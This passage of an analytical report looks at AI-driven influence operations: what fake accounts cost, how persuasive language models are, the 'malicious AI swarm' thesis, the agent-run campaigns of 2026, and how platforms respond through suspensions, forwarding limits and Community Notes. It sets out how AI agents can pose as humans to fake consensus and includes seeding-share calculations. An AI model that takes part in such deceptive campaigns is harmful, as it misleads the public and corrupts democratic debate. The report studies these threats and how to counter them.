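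Accounts were already cheap, and AI has not made them much cheaper. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, introduced an index of what sellers charge to pass the text-message check for a new account. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. Prices are high in Japan and Australia because of SIM card costs and photo ID rules, neither of which depends on AI. At the US price, 1,000 checks cost $260, but 1,000 verified accounts cost more because many attempts fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large seller and over 90% with another.

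Fake reactions were cheap too. The Cambridge page cites a 2022 study in which about ten euros bought 200 comments or 90,000 views. But a few cents could not buy an organiser an account that could hold a conversation.

AI helps much less with gaining an audience. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) found some use of generative AI in every influence network it described, but the networks' followings differed enormously.

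| Network | Accounts and pages removed | AI use described | Followers | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian, posing as a think tank | 24 | Photos, videos, biographies, research articles | up to 400 | $6,400 |
| Ukrainian and Bulgarian, posing as local news | 88 | Articles | 500 | none reported |
| Iranian, posing as Americans | 35 | Some of the posts | 79,400 | none reported |
| French and Spanish, aimed at France and Africa | 38 | No details | up to 189,600 | $21,400 |
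| Israeli, working for hire | 1,263 | Automated comments | up to 280,500 | $100 |

The "up to" figures add together Facebook and Instagram followers, some of whom may be the same people. The Russian network had the most elaborate personas, including invented analysts who spoke to the camera, yet it spent at least $16 per follower on advertising, while the French and Spanish network spent about 11 cents. The Israeli network used AI comments to make its main accounts look popular, which may have helped it grow. But follower counts can include fake accounts, and the comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of the subject or the country.

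Trust usually takes the longest to acquire, which is why Dark Clark used a research centre with real employees. Chatbots may sometimes provide it without that effort, because someone who would ignore an unknown account might believe the same claim from a chatbot. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, chatbots made by Google and Microsoft repeated false claims from the video that accused James Talarico of misconduct.

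### A larger budget but the same share

If a group has N real members and the required seeding share is s, the organiser needs

n = Ns/(1 − s)

personas, because the personas count as members once they join. A lower cost per persona raises the number an organiser can afford. It does not change s, which depends on how members respond to one another.

On a platform with 100 million users, 1,000 convincing personas are 0.001% of users. If they join a forum with 3,000 real active members, they make up a quarter of its 4,000 apparent members. The same share overturned a convention in the face-naming experiment, though members of a real forum may hold their opinions more firmly than the players held on to a name.

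Making up a quarter of the large platform would take 33 million personas. At ten cents each, the text-message checks would cost $3.3 million, less than three months of the IRA's budget, so money is not the main obstacle. The supply of checks might run out, since sellers list millions for the US and UK, and the platform would probably notice a one-third increase in its membership. A forum would probably also notice 1,000 newcomers in one month.

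With AI, an organiser can cheaply run a persona that discusses football or gardening for a year before it mentions politics. The organiser can also keep the seeds active for longer once the campaign starts. In the earlier worked example, adoption fell back to zero if the seeds left before the handoff, and an organiser who has to pay wages might withdraw them too soon. AI could therefore make some campaigns succeed by letting them last longer, even if the critical share stays the same.

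### A Russian site before and after AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) measured how AI affected DC Weekly, the imitation Washington news site that carried the story of Zelensky's yachts. The study analysed 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the site's operators copied articles from other outlets almost word for word. After that, they had a language model rewrite them, often with instructions to slant them, such as by taking a cynical tone towards NATO. They also had a model score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to use.

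Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in an earlier, busier period, which the researchers used for comparison because the site had slowed in the two months before the change. The site also began to draw on a wider range of sources, including Russian state media and Fox News. A measure of topic diversity rose from 0.29 to 0.45, although it captures the mix of topics within each article better than the range across the whole site. In a survey experiment, articles from the AI period were as persuasive as earlier ones.

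Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other things may have changed at the site at the same time. Most of these articles were there to make DC Weekly look like a real news outlet, not to spread the campaign's invented stories. The site had already been copying articles almost for free, so AI probably helped mainly by letting it slant any article as it wanted. The study shows that AI increased the supply of propaganda without making it less convincing, but it did not measure whether more readers passed on the planted stories.

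### More persuasive contact

AI could reduce the required share if each contact with a persona had more effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

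A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions by 2.9 points more than a 200-word message by the same model, which made it 41% more persuasive. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points, or 52%. These figures imply that a message moved the average participant by about seven points and a conversation by about ten. The points measure average agreement, so a ten-point shift does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. A month later, the GPT-4o conversations retained between 36% and 42% of their effect.

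Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points on average. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with a simple instruction to be persuasive. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model from about six points to nine, roughly level with one version of the much larger GPT-4o. An organiser therefore doesn't need the most expensive model. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI has since become more persuasive than skilled human persuaders in written conversation.

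Under the critical-mass equation, if each persona influences other members as much as w ordinary supporters would, the critical share in the earlier worked example becomes 1/(8w + 1). That share falls from 11.1% when w is 1 to 7.7% when w is 1.5 and 5.9% when w is 2. It would fall to 1% only if each persona had the influence of more than 12 ordinary supporters. Nobody has measured w for AI personas, and a 50% advantage in a conversation does not necessarily make w 1.5.

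In simple contagion the gain is smaller, because people who accept a message pass it on without using the model. If 10,000 seeds bring in 0.3 people each instead of 0.2, while everyone after them still brings in 0.2, the total rises from 12,500 to 13,750, and the chain dies out as quickly as before.

The participants were also paid to have these conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average, whereas most people on social media can ignore a stranger's reply. If one in 100 readers had such a conversation and moved ten points, the average shift across all readers would be a tenth of a point. Persuasive models are therefore likely to be more useful in a forum where members already talk to one another than in the comments under a celebrity's post.

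### Personas that seem independent

Twenty people who reach the same conclusion separately are much better evidence than one person with 20 accounts. Statisticians express this as an effective number of sources,

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of sources and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If readers think that 20 accounts have a correlation of 0.5, the accounts are worth about two independent people. At 0.05, they are worth about ten. Readers do not calculate this, but they probably notice when several accounts use the same phrases.

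The South Korean agents of 2012 revealed themselves by repeating one another. A language model can give each persona its own history, vocabulary and reasons. This variety could matter for complex contagion, because followers of the Danish researchers' Twitter bots responded more to several different bots than to repeated posts from one.

Most evidence on crowds comes from human groups and scripted bots, so it is uncertain how strongly people would conform to a group of AI personas they took for people. One reason to doubt that they would conform strongly is that a single honest dissenter prevented most of the wrong answers in Asch's experiments. A real forum is likely to have many dissenters, unless the organiser can drive them away.

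Successful seeding may also make later seeding less effective. If people come to expect fake supporters, they will treat every supporter, including genuine ones, as weaker evidence. Starting a cascade could then take more seeds, as Poojary and Berry's model predicts.

### Cheap trials of many messages

Most messages fail, but an organiser who can write thousands may need only one success. On Twitter in 2011 and 2012, about one cascade in 4,000 reached 100 people. If each message independently has that chance, p, the probability that at least one of m messages reaches 100 people is 1 − (1 − p)^m. Increasing the number of messages from 1,000 to 2,400, the same proportional increase as at DC Weekly, raises this probability from 22% to 45%. With 12,000 messages, it is 95%.

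This calculation assumes that each message succeeds or fails independently, but posts from the same accounts are likely to fail together. A cascade that reaches 100 people may also be far from the point where it can continue without further seeding. Sending more messages raises the chance that one spreads widely by luck, but it does not raise the typical reproduction number.

Organisers could do better by testing messages and promoting the ones that work, but every trial needs real viewers. Suppose 1% of viewers share one version of a post and 1.2% share another. A standard test needs about 43,000 viewers per version to detect that difference reliably. If the rates are 1% and 3%, about 800 viewers per version are enough. AI makes it almost free to produce more versions but doesn't make viewers easier to get. Cheap generation therefore helps most when one message is far better than the rest,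 or when the organiser already has a large audience.

Luck limits how much anyone can learn from such trials. In Music Lab, the same song could succeed in one world and fail in another with a similar audience. A message that does best in a small trial may have benefited from a few early shares, and the next audience may ignore it.

### The warning about fabricated consensus

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) argues that these advantages could reinforce one another. The paper defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep their identities and memories, pursue shared goals in different voices, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Its 22 contributors include Andrea Baronchelli, who worked on the naming games, and Nicholas Christakis, who worked on the Honduran trial.

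On this view, the IRA's weak results in 2016 are weak evidence of what a swarm could do, because human staff could not keep thousands of distinct characters active all day or revise every message as soon as reactions came in. A swarm also does not have to win over a whole platform, since it could enter many small communities, including ones on opposite sides of a political divide, and voice the same opinion in each in terms members find natural. People who belong to several of these communities would then seem to find agreement everywhere.

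The blue-green experiment strengthens this argument, because most societies in it switched once their members learned what others preferred. A swarm might cause a similar switch with false information in a community where many people privately lean towards a position but think they are alone. It would only need to persuade them that others agree. Once enough of them had spoken up, the agreement would be real, and removing the swarm might not reverse it.

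Schroeder and colleagues add that swarms could harass opponents until they stop posting, which would remove the dissenters who might otherwise break the apparent consensus. Swarms could also fill the web with text that later language models are trained on. Even a swarm that everyone recognised could do damage, because people who suspect much of the conversation is fake may also stop trusting real people.

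The article presents these harms as dependent on how platforms rank posts, what earns money and how well institutions respond. People may also react by moving to smaller groups or relying more on professional journalism. The article argues that known mechanisms could combine to cause these harms, but it does not measure a swarm that has changed a community's beliefs. The step from false agreement to real belief is the least certain, because the blue-green experiment did not test false information.

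### Why sceptics expect less

People don't have more time to read when posts become cheaper to produce. In the Twitter study of the 2016 election, posts from national news media far outnumbered Russian ones in the average feed. An organiser who produces ten times as much still has to compete for the same attention, and advertisers, news sites and rival campaigns can use AI too. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that users and ranking software may respond to a flood of AI posts by favouring famous people and established accounts. New personas would then find it harder to get an audience.

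Evidence up to late 2025 supports the sceptics. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report by the investigations firm Graphika on AI-assisted campaigns, found that AI had made production faster and larger in scale, but quality stayed low and the campaigns reached few real users. Some articles on fake news sites still contained instructions to the model. One Chinese network, Shadow Play, had 120 million views on YouTube for some 4,500 videos, or about 27,000 each, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy judged that it had failed to attract organic engagement.

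Sadek and Fulde-Hardy also looked at GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose leaked documents describe a system that collects data on individuals and writes messages tailored to them. The documents show what the company wanted to build or sell, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of such a campaign.

Investigators are more likely to find clumsy campaigns than careful ones, so this record may underestimate what AI can do. Public counts of likes and shares would also miss a persona that slowly changed the views of a small forum. But the possibility of undetected successes is not evidence that they happened. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign campaigns, but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question.

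### The autonomous campaigns of 2026

In September 2026, The New York Times reported on campaigns that came closer to the swarms described in *Science*. According to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), operators in Iran, China and Israel used open Chinese models to create hundreds of agents, which set up networks of fake accounts and filled them with political posts. US officials said this was one of the first times that agents based on Chinese models handled every stage of a campaign. People with knowledge of the campaigns called them crude.

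A company called IntelEye ran one of the Israeli campaigns. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, said it had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to AI agents, but only about 1,000 worked (Smith, 2026, *China, Iran, Israeli groups weaponize AI*). At that rate, if accounts sell for ten cents each, each working account costs a dollar. The agents commented on posts about the Israeli election to increase engagement, but Sellek said they had little success.

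Sellek described the project as defensive research, which would give the company a reason to play down its effects. Because the agents posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, the campaign is a better test of whether agents can start conversations than of whether they can move a group towards one belief.

The Iranian campaign attracted more people. Its 35 accounts posed as ordinary Americans and shared memes against the Republican Party, and nearly 80,000 accounts followed them. An earlier Iranian network had about 300 accounts and pages, but only about 41,000 followers on Instagram and minimal engagement from real users, according to The Record. The newer network's larger following therefore did not come from using more seeds.

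It is less clear how much AI contributed. The newspaper's sources described the accounts as the work of agents, whereas Meta, apparently describing the same network, wrote only that AI had generated some of the posts. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that Meta rated the campaign's reach as "moderate" and its engagement as "meaningful but limited". The operators also asked politicians and news outlets to produce content with them, which could have lent the campaign credibility, but none agreed.

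These cases show that agents can do most of the seeding, and that at least one network that used AI gained a substantial following. None of the published figures shows a handoff to self-sustaining spread or a change in belief. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) reported in October that there was still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. Models keep improving, and results from hundreds of crude agents are weak evidence of what thousands of better ones might do.

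### Measurements that would settle the dispute

Follower counts are not enough to determine whether a cascade has become self-sustaining, because they leave out both the share of artificial personas in a community and what happens after the seeding stops. A platform would have to publish the number of personas and real active members in each community that a network entered. It could then count how many people unconnected to the network took up the claim each week after the personas stopped posting. Steady or rising numbers would suggest that the claim was spreading without the personas, provided that no news story or other campaign was keeping it alive.

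Search data can help measure attention outside the accounts an organiser controls. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) introduces a new study by the Clemson researchers that tracks Storm-1516's stories about Zelensky from social media into Google searches. People who search for a story may believe it, doubt it or be curious, so belief has to be measured separately, with surveys before and after exposure, ideally where exposure to the personas is random.

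An experiment could test whether AI lowers the critical share. Researchers could set up private forums for volunteers who know that some members may be planted, and vary the planted share from, say, 5% to 30%. People would write the planted posts in half of the forums, and AI would write them in the other half, with the same position and number of posts. The researchers would then withdraw the planted members and keep surveying the volunteers. If the AI forums tipped at a smaller share, AI would have made planted members more influential as well as cheaper. If both kinds tipped at the same share, AI would still let organisers seed more and larger groups, but each group would need the same planted share as before.

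## Removing accounts and slowing posts once real people are spreading them

In the models, a spread that still depends on an organiser's accounts dies out when they are removed, but removing them changes little once real people can sustain the spread on their own.

Once real people are spreading a claim, a platform can still slow it by lowering the reproduction number R. Suppose 1,000 people are spreading the claim and R is 1.2. Ten generations later, about 6,200 people are spreading it and about 31,000 more have joined. If the platform instead cuts R to 0.9 at the start, the tenth generation has about 350 people, and no more than 9,000 will ever join. To make that cut, the platform has to prevent one in four successful shares, but it doesn't need to know who started the claim. If it waits while R is 1.2, the number of current spreaders doubles about every four generations, and so does the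 number who will still join after the cut.

Hiding some adopters can work in a similar way when people adopt only after enough others have. In the critical-mass example, if a platform made more than one ninth of adopters look to everyone else like non-adopters, adoption would fall back to zero, even if the whole group had already adopted and no longer needed its seeds.

### Twitter's suspensions in January 2021

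After a crowd attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter suspended Donald Trump and about 70,000 other accounts within days. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Stefan McCabe and colleagues studied the effects using a panel of more than 500,000 American users matched to voter records. According to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*, Twitter suspended 1,361 members of the panel. They made up about 0.25% of the panel but had shared 24% of its misinformation, which the study measured by counting links to websites known for misinformation.

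If everyone else had behaved as before, the suspensions would have cut the panel's misinformation by about a quarter. Any further fall came from people Twitter had not suspended. About 26% of the remaining users had followed at least one suspended account, and these followers retweeted less misinformation afterwards, partly because they could no longer retweet the suspended accounts. Other users left Twitter by choice. *Study shows banning false information traffickers online can improve public discourse* (2024) reports that the number of panel members sharing QAnon conspiracy theories fell from about 650 to about 200 in two weeks.

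Nobody has reliably measured how much of the fall in sharing came from the suspended accounts and how much from their followers. Miller and Hendrix (2024) explain in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* that McCabe and colleagues could not separate the size of the suspensions' effects from the effects of the riot and the news coverage that followed. Some of the sharing may also have moved to networks such as Telegram and Gab. The suspended members of the panel were real people, so the McCabe study is better evidence about lowering R by removing heavy spreaders than about removing planted accounts.

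Suspensions look less effective over a longer period. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) analysed tweets about COVID-19 vaccines from February 2020 to December 2022 and sorted the accounts into 25 communities whose members often retweeted one another. The community that contained Trump's account produced a much smaller share of these tweets after the suspensions. But from March 2021, when Twitter also began suspending accounts that repeatedly posted medical misinformation, two neighbouring communities grew. The odds that a vaccine tweet came from right-wing influencers were 3.6 times what earlier trends predicted, and for right-wing commentators they were 2.7 times. The combined share of tweets from vaccine-sceptical communities rose from about 25% to about 60%.

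The two studies can both be right, because the first covers misinformation in general over a few months and the second covers one subject over almost three years. The second study also reports only associations, and its main measure is a share, which rises when the other side loses interest. Broniatowski and colleagues consider it implausible that an outside event caused the whole pattern. But vaccine mandates seem a reasonable candidate for such an event, since they gave opponents a lasting reason to post.

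Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, compared 1,778 Twitter users who had answered a survey before the suspensions with similar Reddit users. The Twitter users shared more extreme news links at first and then drifted back towards the centre, a pattern not seen on Reddit. Conservatives were less likely than others to remain active. Shared links are only indirect evidence of belief, but they suggest that an immediate backlash can fade.

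### Facebook's removal of vaccine content

Facebook began removing false claims about COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020 and extended the policy to all vaccines two months later. *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues, 2023) compared activity and engagement (likes, shares, comments and other reactions) on 206 public anti-vaccine pages and groups with what earlier trends predicted. Facebook had removed 65 of these pages and groups by February 2022.

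| Anti-vaccine venues | Posts compared with trend | Engagement compared with trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pages, where only administrators post | 51% lower | no clear change (between 72% lower and 90% higher) |
| Groups, where any member can post | 68% lower | 33% higher (between 5% and 69% higher) |

The number of posts fell sharply without a detectable fall in engagement. The estimate for pages is too imprecise to rule out a large drop in engagement. Engagement in anti-vaccine groups rose, but not clearly more than in pro-vaccine groups, so general interest in the new vaccines may explain the increase.

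Broniatowski and colleagues attribute the result to Facebook's structure, which gave people several routes to the same material. Pages linked to other pages and could run groups, different groups posted the same links, and the news feed promoted whatever drew reactions. Facebook weakened these connections, cutting the odds that a post on an anti-vaccine page linked to another such page by 70%, but enough links survived to keep the pages connected. New groups also reconnected clusters that the removals had separated. A simulation by the same researchers matched the data best when they assumed that removals shifted demand to the remaining pages instead of reducing it.

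If that explanation is correct, Facebook removed many posts without lowering R much, because people who wanted the material went looking for it. But engagement is a poor measure of belief, since it includes comments by people who disagreed.

### Reaction time and half-life

If a platform removes a post late, most of the people who would have shared it may have already done so. A post's half-life is the time it takes to get half of the direct reactions it will ever get. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, cite estimates of 24 minutes on Twitter, 105 minutes on Facebook, 20 hours on Instagram and almost nine days on YouTube. They then used a model fitted to tweets from 2022, rather than observed removals, to estimate the effect of removing posts within 24 hours, a time limit they took from European Union rules.

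In their model, each harmful post directly causes n further harmful posts if nobody intervenes, and m if the platform removes it after a set delay. The platform removes those further posts after the same delay. The share of harm avoided is then

(n − m)/(1 − m).

For tweets with the hashtag #climatescam, the typical half-life was 7.5 minutes and the typical n, the average number of posts each post directly triggers, was 0.75. At that n, one post leads to an average chain of four posts, including itself. Removal after 24 hours lowers n to about 0.65 and the average chain to about 2.8 posts, which reduces harm by 29%. For #americafirst, where n was 0.44, it reduces harm by 13%. Removal helps more with the more contagious hashtag because each prevented post would have led to more posts.

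Half the reactions come within eight minutes, but removal after a day still has an effect because the model assumes a long tail, with about 14% of reactions to a #climatescam post arriving after the first day. If reactions kept halving every 7.5 minutes, practically none would remain after three hours. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how slowly the later reactions taper off.

Schneider and Rizoiu assume that n is below 1, so all their chains would eventually die out even without removals. For a claim with R = 1.2 after a handoff, a rough estimate based on the #climatescam pattern is that removing every copy after 24 hours would lower R only to about 1.04, so the claim would keep spreading. Lowering R to 0.9 would require removal within about two hours. The platform would also have to find every copy, including those that real people had put in their own words.

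### Combining modest measures

Few platforms could do that for every false claim, so Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, looked at what several weaker measures could achieve together. They fitted a model to 10.5 million tweets from 454 bursts of misinformation around the 2020 US election, then simulated each burst with different measures in place.

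| Simulated measure | Reduction in posts |
|---|---|
| Remove everything on the topic after 30 minutes | 93.8% |
| Remove everything on the topic after four hours | 55.6% |
| Reduce the topic's "virality" by 10% after four hours | 45.3% |
| Prompt users to think, so that they share 10% less | 26.4% |
| Modest combination | 53.3% |

The modest combination includes the 10% drop in sharing. The platform also slows 5% of content after two hours and removes a fifth of that content after four. Accounts that Twitter had banned by early 2021 stay banned, and verified or very large accounts lose access after taking part in three separate incidents. In the simulation, this combination has close to the same effect as removing everything after four hours, but it removes far less content.

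The third row makes slowing posts look easier than it is. The model reduces virality in every five-minute step, and the number of posts depends exponentially on virality, so "10%" can mean stopping far more than one post in ten. The researchers also assume that sharing is a simple contagion, and they leave out the slower process by which people come to believe a claim. Their model reproduced the size of the real bursts well, which is some reason to trust it, but Twitter never tested the combination. The combination's main advantage probably holds even if the percentages are wrong, because reductions at different stages multiply. Three measures that each prevent 10% of successful shares would together lower R from 1.2 to about 0.87.

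### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

In 2018, after rumours of child abductions had led to lynchings in India, WhatsApp began testing a limit of five forwards at a time there and 20 elsewhere. In January 2019 it extended the limit of five worldwide (Fortune, 2019). The company said the test had "significantly reduced forwarded messages".

*Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) simulated a limit of five forwards on networks of public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. The limit slowed the spread by a factor of about ten or more compared with a limit of 256, but a highly contagious message still reached almost everyone. One reason is that a forward can go to a group, and groups could then have 256 members, so five forwards could reach 1,280 people. Another is that nobody in the basic model loses interest, so a limit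 can do little except delay the spread.

About 80% of the images the researchers tracked disappeared from the groups within two days. When they limited how long messages lasted in the model and kept the limit of five, short-lived messages reached only part of the network, while those that lasted longest still reached almost everyone. A delay can therefore prevent some of the spread if people lose interest in the meantime, but it is less effective against a rumour that stays relevant for weeks.

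In April 2020, WhatsApp tightened its forwarding limit so that users could send a message that had already passed through many chats to only one chat at a time. The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020) reports the company's claim that highly forwarded messages fell by 70% within two weeks. Unlike the simulation's result, this drop was measured, but WhatsApp had no comparison group and did not report how many people still saw the rumours by other routes.

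*Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) examined about ten million messages from 1,101 political groups in Brazil and found that users could easily get around WhatsApp's forwarding restrictions. When WhatsApp had labelled content as forwarded many times, 59% of the duplicates of that content lacked the label, so the stricter forwarding limit presumably did not apply to them. These restrictions probably work best on people who forward things casually, and least on committed supporters and organisers.

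### The Yandex claim

An outside event could in principle provide a cleaner test than a platform's policy. If all of an organiser's accounts went offline overnight and other people kept spreading the message at the same rate, the message would probably be past the handoff. Many people thought they were seeing such an event after Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex between 7 and 11 October 2026. Posts on X claimed that Russian-run accounts had stopped posting among supporters of Trump, the Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) in Germany and Reform UK in Britain. Six of these posts together had 6.3 million views, and the French newspaper *Le Parisien* repeated the claim.

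Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable decline in activity among AfD-related communities. On Sunday 11 October, they published 40,365 posts, 4% fewer than a week earlier. Over the previous 11 weeks, their Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38%. The chart people cited most often showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4% of its recent peak, but most of that traffic comes from software that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine, and the chart does not count social media accounts.

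These figures rule out a collapse but don't show whether Russian accounts were present. If such accounts had written 5% of the posts and all had stopped, normal variation would have hidden the loss. Such accounts may also never have depended on Yandex. An outage can show that real people had taken over the spreading only if researchers know which accounts were seeds and can confirm that those accounts stopped. Twitter knew which accounts it had removed in January 2021, but the riot still made the effect of the removals hard to measure.

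### Detection before the handoff

Early removal can work without being complete. In the critical-mass example, cutting the seeding share from 12% to 10% stalls the spread if adoption is still below about a third. But the organiser can add new seeds, so the platform has to keep looking for them.

*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, *PLOS ONE*, November 2026) tested a way to find small AI-written campaigns. Software estimates whether each message is AI-generated, then combines these estimates by user, topic and time. The method recovered clear patterns from artificial campaigns that Grimme had mixed into real posts. In data from the 2024 US presidential election, it found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity.

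A detector that looks at messages one at a time makes too many mistakes, so it is important to combine many messages. Suppose 1% of a million posts belong to a campaign, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 9,000 campaign posts and 49,500 others, so about 85% of the flagged posts will be innocent. A cluster of suspicious posts on one topic within an hour is stronger evidence, although the posts could still come from real supporters who used a chatbot to help write them. Grimme's artificial campaigns had known members, but nobody has a complete list of the real campaigns from 2024. The study tested detection, not whether acting on it would have stopped any spread.

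### Lawful speech and wrongly removed users

A false positive means that a real person loses an account or a post. The problem is larger once real people have taken over the spreading, because removing every fake account would leave most of the spread untouched, and the remaining spreaders are expressing their own views. The volunteers who tweeted the BJP's hashtags in 2019 followed hidden instructions, but they also supported the party. Facebook's removals included 12 pro-vaccine pages and three pro-vaccine groups, though some of these may have broken other rules. Broniatowski and colleagues note that users have accused platforms of censorship and threatened to sue.

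Governments face stricter limits than companies. The Regulatory Review essay *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* favours federal legislation but concedes that the First Amendment broadly protects anonymous political speech. US courts have also been sceptical of disclosure rules that discourage people from speaking. European Union law requires large platforms to assess the risk of manipulation and give approved researchers access to data, which makes covert campaigns easier to study without banning any opinion.

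Bak-Coleman and colleagues favour milder measures partly because removing posts and accounts restricts expression and makes private companies judges of what is true. Forwarding limits don't require anyone to decide whether a message is false, but they also slow genuine warnings and calls to protest.

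## Corrections, context notes and disclosure of the campaign

Once real people are spreading a claim, a platform can also respond without removing their posts, by attaching a correction or reminding them to think before they share. Anyone can also reveal that an organiser planted the first supporters.

The best-studied correction system is Community Notes on X, which began in 2021 as a Twitter pilot called Birdwatch. Volunteers write short, sourced notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note under a post only when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

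### How X decides which notes to show

X's software gives "helpful" ratings a value of 1, "somewhat helpful" 0.5 and "not helpful" 0. As Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, explains, its main component then predicts rater u's rating of note n as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ.

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and iᵤ is how generous the rater usually is. The viewpoints of the rater and the note are fᵤ and fₙ, on a scale that roughly matches left and right in politics. Their product is high when both lean the same way, so it accounts for most of the praise a note gets from its own side. What remains is iₙ, the note's helpfulness score. To appear, a note needs an iₙ of at least 0.40 and an fₙ between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass several further tests.

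The software also pulls scores towards zero, as if every note started with about nine ratings of no helpfulness. If k people have rated a note, and r̄ is their average rating after subtracting the baseline, generosity and viewpoint, the note needs

r̄ ≥ 0.40(1 + 8.97/k).

That is about 0.76 with 10 ratings and 0.44 with 100. The rule stops a handful of friends from publishing a bad note, but it also holds up good ones. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that failed only on helpfulness, and a third of them needed only more ratings of the same quality. X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post. ISD, which researches extremism and disinformation, found a median delay of more than 15 hours.

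Organisers can also plant raters. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5% to 20% of raters, acting together, could keep chosen notes from appearing.

### What a note does to a post

Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) followed 40,074 posts from spring 2023 for which volunteers had proposed notes. They compared each post that got a public note with a mix of posts that never got one, weighted to match how the post had spread before its note appeared. After the note appeared, posts got 46% fewer reposts and about 44% fewer likes than the comparison mix. But over a post's whole life, reposts fell by only a little over a tenth.

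Context notes reduce total engagement only slightly because they come late. According to Laprevotte, they have typically appeared after a post has already received about 80% of its engagement. Cutting the remaining fifth by 46% reduces the total by about 9%.

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) used a different method to study 237,677 posts and estimated that notes reduced spread by 62%. A note also roughly doubled the odds that a user would delete the post. University of Rochester researchers compared posts whose notes fell just above and just below the cutoff for display, where chance largely decides which notes appear. Users were 32% more likely to delete their post if its note was public. The deletion figures use different measures, but both studies suggest that notes influence the people who write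 posts as well as those who read them.

These effects would rarely stop a claim that real people are already spreading. Suppose its reproduction number R is 1.2, and every post carrying it gets a note after 80% of the sharing is over. If successful shares fall in proportion to reposts, R drops only to about 1.09. To bring R below 1, the notes would have to appear before 64% of the sharing was over, probably within the first few hours.

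Most false posts never get a note. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, checked X posts that the news agency AFP had debunked and found notes on 20.5% of them. Before the 2026 midterms, the rating company NewsGuard found no note on 93.1% of the false election posts it examined, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). ISD found that accurate notes about politically charged events often went unpublished. This is a predictable weakness of requiring opponents to agree on a note, and it affects the subjects that influence operations choose most often.

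### AI-written notes

In September 2025 X began letting AI systems propose Community Notes, while volunteers continued to decide which ones appear. A year later, X was showing 86% more notes a day, according to a paper by X's own team, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). The company's Community Writer, which uses versions of its Grok model, wrote 52% of the notes shown in June 2026. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) points out that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system.

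AI has more clearly sped up the writing of notes than their publication. When the Community Writer and someone else both proposed a note on a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. But AI writers receive a post only after users have asked for a note or otherwise questioned it. The median post was about three hours old when it entered the broadest feed and ten hours old when it entered the narrowest. Volunteers must then rate the note. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers the first seven months, found a median wait for a verdict of 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

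Studies disagree on whether X is more likely to show an AI note than a human one.

| Study | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute, all notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues, all notes, February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker, notes on the same posts, November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |

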